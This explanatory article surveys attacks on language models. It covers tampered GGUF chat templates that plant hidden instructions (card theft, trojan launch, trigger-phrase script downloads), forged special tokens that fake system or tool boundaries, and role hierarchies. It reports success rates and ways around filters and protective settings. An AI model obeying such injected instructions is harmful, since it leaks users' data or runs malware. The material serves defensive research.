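The attack was much weaker on Qwen3. In 46% of the failed AgentDojo episodes, the model's reasoning dealt only with the user's task, and in another 28% it ran out of space before finishing its reasoning. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the hidden instructions for the other two models included ready-made details for the tool call. Fogel and colleagues think giving Qwen3 the same details would have closed much of the gap.

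Three of the benchmarks' four built-in defences against prompt injection made little or no difference when tested on Mistral. The fourth cut the attack's success rate on ASB from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. These defences mainly help a model treat web pages, emails and tool results as untrusted, but the template's instruction arrives in the system message, which the model has to treat as trusted to be useful.

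In a more realistic demonstration, the team ran a popular browser agent on a tampered model and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three other trials, where the task never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

### Hugging Face's scans and the companies' replies

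Fogel and colleagues uploaded several tampered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They show that the completed scan of one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, raised no warning. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site checks every file whenever someone changes a repository, but a template that only adds text contains nothing its scanners were built to find.

Pillar Security told Hugging Face about the problem on 6 June 2025. A week later Hugging Face replied that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. Hugging Face planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future designs.

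A repository often holds several GGUF files with different levels of compression, and Fogel found that its page showed the template from only the first. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a tampered one in the file that most people download.

LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied to Pillar on 20 June, the day Pillar contacted it. It considered users responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones. Neither company had committed to a remedy when Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper.

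The companies are right that no software malfunctioned, and PyTorch's maintainers took much the same view of pickle. But LM Studio's model browser didn't show templates, so users couldn't review them there. Hugging Face can also compare the templates in its repositories much more easily than any single user can.

### Searches for tampered templates

Three searches of Hugging Face have produced quite different counts. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's investigation for the software company Splunk, examined about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". Some files had a different template from the one on their page, but most of the differences were stylistic or adapted the template to another runtime.

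Hodgkinson reduced the collection to about 50 unique templates before inspecting them. That seems too few, since Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reports around 2,600 distinct templates that month, not far below the 3,130 that Fogel and colleagues counted in April. The search may have grouped together templates with important differences.

*Canary*, an anonymous audit from 2026, covered 185,000 models and found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty were written to run code in a way that llama-cpp-python once allowed, and four changed the model's behaviour. One of the four inserted a link and told the model not to mention its hidden instructions. Its repository had "test" in the name, so it may have been an experiment. The audit describes its findings as reasons for review, so they aren't evidence of 24 attacks.

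The largest scan, which Düzgün ran for the Malspark project on 26 November 2026, covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It identified five malicious models, which Düzgün attributes to two actors. By the next day, Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of these models. All five were advertised as refusing fewer requests.

### The two campaigns

An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained a trojan (a malicious program that gives an attacker remote control) after its last tensor, in a part of the file that runtimes don't read. The templates were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. If a user ran the command, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. According to Düzgün's analysis, the trojan could steal passwords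 and cryptocurrency, record the screen and webcam, and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November got the trojan without the template that led to it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 1,946 downloads for the two Mir2k models. Many of these downloads probably came before the change, since the count ended only a day after it.

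The same account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected companies to release. These repositories may have been preparation for more uploads.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, with 482 downloads between them. When a very common phrase appeared, their template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and was part of an agent with permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so nobody outside the campaign seems to know what it did.

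### Confirmation and takedown

Düzgün cites more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times or never run it. But one downloaded copy can also serve a whole company, so more people may have been exposed than the download count suggests. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

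The analysis of both campaigns comes from a single researcher, who also offers a tool for detecting such files. Others have confirmed parts of the analysis. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. It also reports that a model file on Ollama's hub had the same hash as one of the malicious files in Düzgün's report. That copy was still available and had 173 downloads.

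*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy, and that an independent check on 28 November found they had 2,807 downloads. So there is good evidence that the files existed and that Hugging Face removed them, but the description of what the trojan does rests on Düzgün's work alone.

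### A rare attack with little protection against it

According to Faisal, the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. A person who downloads a popular model from an established publisher is very unlikely to get one of these templates. The risk is higher for people who want models without refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 such models in July. They usually come from third parties, so users can't simply get them from the original developer.

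The count of five may also be too low, because Düzgün's method could have missed a more careful attacker and the scan covered a single day. Mir2k's templates would have looked harmless a day earlier, although the hidden trojan would already have been detectable.

ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the files, even though the attacks were crude. File size may be part of the reason. KIberblick reads Hugging Face's documentation as limiting its virus scan to files under 2 GB, and one of the Mir2k models has nine billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. But even with smaller files, a virus scan wouldn't have interpreted the templates.

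Few cases are known, which is a reason not to panic about downloaded models. That does less to justify leaving the gap open, because such a file is easy to make and Fogel had described the method more than a year before Düzgün found it in use.

### Comparing defences

The most direct defence is to compare a file's template with the one from the model's original developer. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that lists every line that differs. It should work for both campaigns, because someone reducing a model's refusals has to change its weights but has no obvious reason to change its template. For the Mir2k models, the comparison would have revealed a problem only after 26 November.

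Honest repackagers also change templates, for instance to add a company's own instructions. Fogel and colleagues think the resulting false alarms would make a simple comparison impractical at scale, but that may be too pessimistic for a hub. The GGUF files on Hugging Face share so few distinct templates that the site could review each one once and then review only new ones. Operators can already avoid the embedded template by giving the runtime a copy they have reviewed, as ThreatRoundup recommends.

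A scanner could instead look for suspicious logic, such as a check for a particular phrase followed by a new system instruction. This approach doesn't need an original to compare against, and Fogel and colleagues write that it would have caught their own files. They also warn that attackers can disguise the logic.

Signing helps when a user accepts files only from publishers they already trust. It wouldn't have exposed Mir2k, who could have signed both the clean templates and the later ones. Pinning a version, which KIberblick recommends, protects against such later changes. Someone who had kept Mir2k's first version would have had a clean template but also a dormant trojan.

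It would be fairly easy for Hugging Face to show the template for every file and for LM Studio to show it before a download. Few people will read several hundred lines of Jinja, so a notice that the template differs from the developer's would probably help more than the full text. A runtime could also show users the final text that the model receives, which would expose a hidden instruction, but only after something had triggered it.

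Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, writes a new GGUF file with the same weights, removes the bytes after the last tensor and cleans the template. This removes both parts of the Mir2k attack if the tool detects that the template is malicious. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool and advised people to read its code before running it in isolation.

Runtimes could stop templates from adding any text of their own, but this would break tool use and remove protective instructions. Fogel and colleagues tested such instructions on seven models with 100 malicious prompts each. A protective template together with a protective system prompt raised the average refusal rate from 61% to 73%. They conclude that controlling who writes templates is better than restricting what templates can do.

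As with custom code, isolation helps even when every check on the file has missed the tampering, because the timdedid template could do its damage only through an agent that could run commands.

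## Special tokens and the text that imitates them

An attacker who tampers with a template has to get someone to download the file, but an outsider who can't change any file can still write text that the model will read, such as a chat message, a web page or a tool result. If that text contains the characters that the template puts between messages, the model may mistake them for a real boundary and treat what follows as a message from the user or the operator.

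### A string, a number and a vector

A special token is a vocabulary entry that a developer reserves for marking structure, such as the start of a message. Qwen's documentation warns that the term's meaning depends on context, and people use it for three things. The first is the string, the visible characters in the template. The second is the reserved number, the entry's place in the vocabulary. The third is the vector, the row of the embedding table that the number selects. The model calculates only with the vector, whose values come from training.

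Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, marks the start of an answer with a 13-character string, the word "assistant" enclosed in vertical bars and then angle brackets. The software developer Willison (2024) shows two ways to encode this string in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*.

| Encoding | Numbers |
|---|---|
| As a special token | 32001 |
| As ordinary text | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

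The number 29989 appears twice because it stands for the vertical bar. Both sequences represent the same text, so an application's logs don't show which one the model received.

The tokenizer determines whether a string becomes a special token or ordinary text. Before splitting text by its ordinary rules, a typical tokenizer searches for the strings in a table of added tokens and replaces each match with its number. By then the template has joined the whole conversation into one text, and nothing in that text shows which characters came from the template and which from a user. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this to SQL injection, an attack in which a website pastes text from a form into a database command and the database runs part of that text as code.

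Libraries differ in how they handle text that imitates a special token. Transformers converts it to the token's reserved number by default. Torchtune, a PyTorch library for further training, encodes it as ordinary text, and OpenAI's tokenizer library stops with an error.

Qwen's tokenizer originally treated special-token strings in a text as ordinary characters. Qwen's *tokenization note* says this default "used to be the correct one" but conflicted with community practice, so the developers changed it, knowing that the original behaviour was safer. A comment in Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme* told users that the default "now has injection attack prevention off". Users could turn the protection back on with one argument.

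### The argument that outsiders can't forge a boundary

Special tokens seem to offer a simple protection, which rests on two premises:

1. Only the template can put a reserved number into the model's input.
2. The model treats only a reserved number as a boundary between messages.
3. Therefore, an outsider who can only write text can't forge a boundary.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. It is fairly modest, since an outsider could still write a persuasive instruction in plain words. Two studies from September 2026 provide most of the evidence for or against the premises.

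### Who can write the reserved numbers

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 of the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public hub, excluding 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers wouldn't load without custom code. For each repository, they ran test conversations through the template to see which reserved numbers it produced. They then put the corresponding strings in a user's message (alone, inside a sentence, repeated, and in unusual Unicode forms) and checked whether the output contained a reserved number.

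It did for all 256 tokenizers. Willison thought Transformers' function for applying a chat template should handle the problem, but he wanted confirmation. The audit found that 99.6% were forgeable through that function too.

The usual advice is to turn on `split_special_tokens`, a setting Transformers has had since August 2023. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, it makes the tokenizer split special tokens like other text and is off by default. All the tokenizers in the audit have this setting, but 56.6% remained forgeable with it on.

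| Developer | Tokenizers | Still forgeable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| NVIDIA | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The setting fails because it affects only tokens whose special flag is on. This flag is a true-or-false value beside each added token in the tokenizer's files. *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, lists a Qwen model's 26 added tokens. The flag is on for 14 of them, including the markers that open and close messages, and off for the other 12, including those around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. Tool and reasoning markers also stayed forgeable most often in the audit.

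Developers probably leave the flag off to keep tool-call and reasoning markers in the model's output. When a runtime turns that output back into text, it can drop all flagged tokens so that users don't see them. But the program that carries out tool calls needs to find the markers around each call, and an application may need the reasoning markers to separate the reasoning from the answer. The same flag also controls what outsiders can forge in the model's input, but developers seem to have set it with the output in mind.

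A separate count in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) supports this finding. They examined 400 popular chat models, many of which share a tokenizer, and found 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, which cover 255 models (64%), the setting leaves tool or reasoning markers forgeable. This share is slightly higher than in the audit, probably because Zhan and colleagues also counted markers that the template itself might not write.

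Runtimes may not prevent text that imitates a special token from being encoded as the real one. Zhan and colleagues tried six markers in vLLM 0.11.0, and all six reached the model as reserved token IDs from both user messages and tool results. Ding (2025) reported in *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, that reserved tokens in ordinary user text could also crash vLLM.

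The first premise is therefore false for popular open-weight models under default settings, and for more than half of them under the recommended setting. This shows that outsiders can get the number into the input, but it doesn't show how the model will respond.

### Whether the model needs the reserved number

Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of encoding markers as reserved numbers rather than as ordinary tokens. In their test, an attacker controls the result of one tool call and writes text that imitates the end of that result and the start of a system message, which tells the model to call a different tool. The researchers gave the model the same characters in both encodings.

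The second encoding also makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, and the added length alone could disturb the model. To control for this, the team made a third version that keeps the reserved numbers but splits a few ordinary words into unusually small pieces to match the second version's length. Its success rate was always within 1.7 percentage points of the original attack's, so the added length had little effect.

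The table compares the two equal-length versions on InjecAgent, a public set of simulated attacks. Each row covers 400 cases, in which the attacker tries either to cause direct harm or to steal data. The last column gives the success rate when the attacker wrote role labels in plain words without markers.

| Model | Attack | Reserved numbers | Ordinary tokens | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
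| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | Harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | Theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% |

For the first three models, replacing the reserved numbers with ordinary tokens lowered the success rate by 39 to 66 points. Llama and Seed-OSS followed instructions with imitation markers less often than instructions with plain labels. The second premise is nearly true of these models, though Llama still followed an instruction with plain labels about half the time.

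Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a fall of only 8 points for harm and almost none for theft. The appearance of the markers matters much more for this model. When the researchers encoded the markers as ordinary tokens and capitalised the first letter of each, its success rate fell by a further 39 points. The same change moved the other models' success rates by less than 10 points in either direction.

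The model's reasoning seems to explain the exception. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B followed the imitation markers in 35.8% of the harm cases, down from 75.3%, while the rate for reserved numbers rose slightly. The gap between the two encodings grew from 8 to 50 percentage points. Reasoning apparently lets the model infer from the text that a new message is supposed to have begun, a step that reserved numbers don't require.

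An earlier study by Deng and colleagues found that the encoding had no effect on Qwen3-8B. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to how that study measured success. It recorded the probability of the attacker's tool call, which was above 99% in every case, so any difference could hardly show. Zhan's team split the markers into single characters, as Deng's had, but counted successful attacks instead and found that the success rate fell by 54 points.

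The effect is smaller in complete tasks, where even the original attack often fails. In 409 AgentDojo cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, the reserved numbers raised the success rate by 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B.

### The vector behind the number

A reserved number can affect the model only through the vector it selects. Zhan and colleagues tested this by leaving all the tokens in place and changing only the vectors at the markers' positions.

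On Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of the harm cases with the original vectors, 96.1% with the vector of a different special token, and 98.4% with the vector of the most similar ordinary token. With the average vector of the pieces that spell out the marker, it succeeded in only 58.4%. So the attack works on Llama with any vector that is similar enough, even one that belongs to an ordinary word. On Qwen3-8B, the attack was also as effective with another special token's vector as with the original vectors, but it was less effective with the vector of the most similar ordinary token.

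Models seem to learn this response during conversational training. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after that training. In each case, the later version responded more strongly to the reserved tokens, and none of the earlier versions preferred them. During training, these tokens appear only at real boundaries, so no examples teach the model to treat them as unreliable.

This also gives attackers a way around the recommended setting. A simulated attacker tried more than a hundred alternative spellings per model, none of which produced a reserved number, and the researchers tested the best one on new cases. On Llama 3.1 it succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the best attack without a defence. The figures for GLM-4.5 were 70.4% and 72.0%. On three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens with vectors close to those of the markers.

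The second premise is therefore false even for the models that initially seemed to support it. Most crude imitations fail on these models, but an attacker can find better ones by running a model and searching its vocabulary, which anyone can do if the weights are open.

### Why the audit's authors found appearance more important

Yang and colleagues also tested what makes a forged boundary work, and their results seem at first to contradict Zhan's. They gave five models 296 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive. The user's message contained the text to process, which included an instruction to output a certain code instead. The system message described only the task.

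| What came before the injected instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No marker | 62.4% |
| Forged user message, markers as ordinary tokens | 92.8% |
| Forged user message, markers as reserved numbers | 99.9% |

Text that looked like a boundary raised the success rate by 30.4 percentage points, and using the reserved token numbers raised it by only another 7.1. Misspelled markers worked 93.0% of the time. With a differently worded instruction, the appearance of a boundary added only 7 points, because that instruction worked 85% of the time without any marker.

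The choice of models alone can't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In Zhan's tests, the reserved numbers raised the attack success rate on that model by 50 to 58 percentage points. In this study they raised it by only 0.3 points, because 99.7% of the attacks succeeded without them.

A better explanation is where the attacker's text appears. A model normally follows instructions in the user's message, so an attacker whose text is already there gains little by forging a boundary. A tool result is supposed to be data, so the attacker in Zhan's tests had more to gain by making the model treat the tool result as finished. The requested action may also matter, because a model is less likely to refuse to print a code than to call a harmful tool.

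Yang and colleagues then used the system message to warn the models that the user's message was data and that they should ignore any instructions in it. This made the user's message more like a tool result, and the reserved numbers mattered far more for two of the models.

| Model, with the warning | No marker | Ordinary tokens | Reserved numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
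| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped almost every plain instruction but almost no forged boundaries with reserved numbers. Nearly all attacks failed on Gemma and nearly all succeeded on GPT-OSS, so the encoding couldn't make much difference. On Qwen3.8, the warning lowered the success rate of plain instructions from 89.9% to 65.2% and that of forged boundaries with reserved numbers from 100% to 45.9%, making a forged boundary less effective than no marker.

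Together, the two studies suggest that reserved numbers help an attacker most when the model has some reason to distrust the surrounding text, since the attacker doesn't need them if the model would obey the text anyway. An operator who adds a warning may therefore conclude from tests with plain instructions that it works, even though a forged boundary would still get past it.

Tool markers are a particular concern because the recommended setting often misses them. Zhan and colleagues forged tool results using only the markers that the setting misses. On the four models they tested, the reserved numbers raised the success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, though these attacks were weaker than forged system messages. In Yang's tests on Qwen3.8, forged tool results succeeded 66.2% of the time with the reserved numbers and 14.5% without them. On Ministral, they rarely succeeded with or without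 the reserved numbers.

### Filtering the text

One remedy is to search incoming text for the markers and delete them, replace them with a placeholder, or escape them by substituting similar-looking characters. This kind of filter is easy to add and doesn't require changes to the tokenizer.

How much harm filtering out special-token strings does to legitimate text depends on the application. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) considers such a filter for AI agents that analyse software, and finds that it should rarely misfire because these strings seldom occur in C code. They are much more common in writing about language models. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the coding company Sourcegraph, a developer complained that the company's assistant had rejected files from a project for learning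 about such models. Another participant confirmed that this was a deliberate protection against prompt injection.

To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the model's own markers. The model had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers or black them out. When a filter deleted the markers, the models answered 2.2% of the questions correctly. Replacing the markers with placeholders or similar-looking characters raised the score to 23.0% and 24.1% respectively, but only on questions that didn't depend on the exact text. Even with no filter the score was 8.5%, partly because a model that tries to copy an end-of-message marker ends its own message. These artificial questions show that filters destroy information, but not how often the loss would affect real users.

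Filters also miss imitations that aren't on their lists. According to the study of software agents, an attacker can use other brackets or a plain heading, and the possible variations are endless. In Yang's tests, misspelled markers worked 93.0% of the time whichever filter was on.

### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose nameless tokenization, which changes the encoding without altering the text. A special token keeps its number and vector but no longer has a string that the tokenizer will recognise.

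The method encodes the template's markers separately from all other text. The software copies the tokenizer and empties the copy's table of added tokens, so the copy cannot turn a marker's string into its reserved number. It then runs the chat template with a placeholder for each message. Every marker in the result must have come from the template, so the software writes the reserved numbers for these directly. It passes the messages and the rest of the template's text through the copy.

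Yang and colleagues state the guarantee as E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t, where E(t) is the set of numbers that the text produces and C is the set of reserved numbers that the template uses. In other words, no text from an outsider can produce a reserved number. This guarantee comes from the construction of the tokenizer, whereas a filter has to anticipate each dangerous string. The team also tried 16,415 altered versions of the markers. Standard tokenization produced a reserved number for 27.3% of them, the recommended setting for 5.1%, and nameless tokenization for none.

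The method requires no further training and has very little effect on normal use. On prompts without an attack, the model received exactly the same tokens as before. Accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% under standard tokenization, a difference the researchers attribute to random variation in one model. On the questions about markers, the score rose from 8.5% to 59.9%.

The guarantee covers the encoding but not the model's response to the text. The table gives the average success rates with the system message that only described the task. The rates for forged tool results cover the two models whose templates have a tool role.

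| Defence | Forged user message | Forged system message | Forged tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% |
| Delete markers | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Use a placeholder | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Use similar characters | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% |

Nameless tokenization was by far the best defence against forged tool results. It did little against forged user messages, where deletion worked better because it also removes the text that looks like a boundary. On Ministral with the added warning, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time with deletion and 23.3% with nameless tokenization. An operator whose users never need to mention markers might reasonably prefer deletion for that model, although deletion was worse than nameless tokenization on Qwen3.8 with the same warning.

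Nameless tokenization raised the average success rate of attacks using forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%. Yang and colleagues explain that the instruction becomes part of the user's real message, which the model tends to follow, instead of staying in a separate, forged one. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama 3.1 but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8. All three filters also raised the average.

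The team concludes that nameless tokenization has no drawbacks and should be the default. The case for this default is good, since no application needs users to be able to write reserved numbers by accident. But the claim that it has no drawbacks holds only for ordinary use, and operators should test forged system messages on their own model before relying on nameless tokenization.

### Putting the separation into a runtime

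The software has to distinguish untrusted parts of the input from the rest, but some applications join the conversation into one text before sending it to the runtime, which then can't separate the parts.

According to its documentation, the runtime llama.cpp has a template engine that labels text from the user as input and keeps the label while the template rearranges or joins the pieces. The server can then treat markers as special tokens only in the parts that came from the template. A few templates build a marker from the role name in the message. The engine counts such a marker as user input, so it stops working as a special token.

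Zhan and colleagues built an encoder on much the same principle as nameless tokenization. It changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo, and agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with it as without. They also found that Kimi-K2's five reserved numbers for tool markers are in its ordinary vocabulary instead of the table of added tokens. Emptying the table isn't enough for that model, so the encoder has to exclude those five numbers explicitly. Nameless tokenization should need the same exclusion.

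Other software can also undo this separation when a developer intends it. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes tokens that exist only as numbers, so users have no string to type for them. Yet Yang and colleagues could forge boundaries in Ministral 3 8B, a Mistral model, by writing text that standard tokenization turned into reserved numbers. The protection apparently depends on using a tokenizer that follows Mistral's design.

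### Training the model to respect the boundary

None of these encoding changes trains a model to resist instructions written in plain words. Developers can train models to treat instructions and data differently, but this sometimes lowers accuracy on normal tasks. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with one such method, ASIDE, and almost none of their attacks worked. Its accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a similar model without that training. Nameless tokenization gave no further benefit with ASIDE, and on a model trained with another method it raised the success rate of forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%.

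*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains four new vectors that mark where the trusted instruction and the untrusted data each begin and end, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On AlpacaFarm, a standard test, this cut the success rate of prompt injection from 55–94% to zero on four models, with little change in answer quality. On a harder test, 2–13% of attacks still succeeded.

The placement of the vectors mattered. When the researchers put all four at the start of the input, 23.1% of the AlpacaFarm attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded. Forging the new markers raised the success rate by at most half a percentage point, but the training had included the same kinds of forgery. The team didn't report a search for ordinary tokens with similar vectors, the method that recovered most of the attack in Zhan's experiments.

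## Roles and their order of authority

Each message in a prompt has a role label, such as `system` or `user`, that shows where it came from. Developers train models to obey some roles over others when instructions conflict. An attacker who makes part of a web page look like a message from the user is trying to get the model to treat that text as having the user's authority.

### Label, rank and authority

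The word "role" can refer to three things. The first is the label in the prompt, which the application sets and the chat template writes out. The second is the label's rank, meaning how readily the model learned in training to obey messages that carry it. The third is the real authority of whoever is behind the message. For example, the owner of a mailbox, unlike a stranger, may decide where its contents go.

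Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise her new emails. One claims to be from her and asks the assistant to send last month's invoices to another address.

| Who wrote the email and how it arrived | Label | Rank | Writer's real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger wrote it, and the assistant fetched it | Tool | None | None |
| The user wrote it from another account, and the assistant fetched it | Tool | None | Full |
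| A stranger wrote it, and the user pasted it into the chat as plain text | User | The user's | None |

When the assistant fetches a stranger's email, the label and rank match the stranger's authority, and the assistant should ignore any request in the email. If the user wrote the email herself, the assistant will ignore a request she was entitled to make, but it can check with her. Pasting a stranger's email into a user message is riskier, because the label correctly shows who sent the message but not who wrote the pasted text.

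A model may mistake a stranger's email for the user's own text if it sounds like her, even when the email is correctly labelled.

### How the order developed

Early language models only continued text, so a model might follow one question with another. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that people got answers by writing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Companies later replaced these words with labels that software inserts, and added more roles as engineering needs arose, without an overall plan. OpenAI's ChatML format had three roles: system, user and assistant.

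The labels didn't specify which message a model should follow when two conflicted. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models often gave an application developer's system message the same priority as text from users or strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool results last.

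Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI distinguished lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones from those that don't, because a model that never obeyed lower-ranking messages would be useless. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant, the model should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

The researchers generated training examples for instructions that are compatible and for instructions that conflict. For compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an instruction to print a greeting.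 The right answer lists the verbs in that instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool result as one to ignore.

This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against revealing its system message by 63%. Although the training included no jailbreaks, it also raised the model's resistance to them by more than 30%. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. But the trained model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

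OpenAI set out a similar order in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* gives the order in the first version (2024) as platform, developer, user and tool. "Platform" meant OpenAI, and "developer" meant a customer building an application on its models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has more levels.

| Level | What belongs to it |
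|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that no message can override |
| System | Other OpenAI rules, and system messages from OpenAI |
| Developer | Developer messages, and defaults that developers can change |
| User | User messages, and defaults that users can change |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any message |

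If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. A higher level can also delegate authority. A tool result, such as an email, normally has no authority, but if the user tells the assistant to follow the email's instructions, they count.

One weakness is that the user label doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text, because the same document describes the role as including "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The Spec therefore gives untrusted text no authority wherever it appears, but the model then has to recognise which parts of a message are untrusted.

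OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version updates the chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

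OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use the Harmony format, which ranks its roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool. XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, from a training tool's documentation, describes the developer role as an addition to the usual three. The system message holds settings such as how much the model should reason, its knowledge cutoff date and its built-in tools.

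The role labels resemble those in the Spec, but different people write the messages. Under the 2025 Spec, only OpenAI could write system messages. Whoever runs an open-weight model can write messages in any role, including the highest. The order therefore can't protect anyone from the operator, though it can still help protect the operator from users and strangers.

### Templates without the role

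Not all other open-weight models have these five roles. An application may send a system message or a tool result to a model whose template has no place for it. What happens then depends on how the template's author wrote the template.

The template for Google's Gemma 2 stops with an error if the conversation contains a system message. Gemma 3's template instead puts the system text at the start of the first user message. Qwen3's template places tool results inside a user message, with a pair of markers around each one. A template with no rule for roles it doesn't recognize can drop messages with those roles without warning.

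Merging roles isn't unique to open-weight models. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic's API also carries tool results inside user messages, as separately marked blocks. A model can learn to give these blocks less authority than the message around them, so a merged format isn't necessarily unsafe. But the model then depends on the inner markers alone to tell tool results from the user's text, and in many open-weight models the usual protection against forged markers doesn't cover those markers.

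When a template merges the system message into the user's text without any markers, the operator's instructions lose their higher rank. Suppose an operator writes "Never reveal customers' addresses" and a user writes "List the customers' addresses." After the merge, both sentences are in one user message. A model following OpenAI's rule for instructions of equal rank would obey the later sentence, which is the user's.

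An error is less convenient but safer, because the operator at least learns that the model doesn't support the role. The obvious workaround, pasting the system text into the user's message by hand, has the same effect as an automatic merge.

Adding the missing role to the template doesn't restore its rank either. A repackager could easily add `developer` to a ChatML template, but if the label wasn't in the model's training data, the model has learned no rank for it. The model might still treat the role correctly based on the word's ordinary meaning, but the operator would have to test this.

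### Shortcuts in learning roles

Even when a template has every role, a model may not have learned to rely on the labels. In the usual training and test data, hostile instructions appear only in low-ranking messages. A model can therefore score well by recognising hostile-sounding text and ignoring the labels.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, checked for this with a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained on data modelled on Wallace's. The system message limited what the model would answer. To either the user's message or the system message, they added a sentence telling the model to ignore those limits. A model that respected roles would refuse when the sentence came from the user and comply when it came from the operator.

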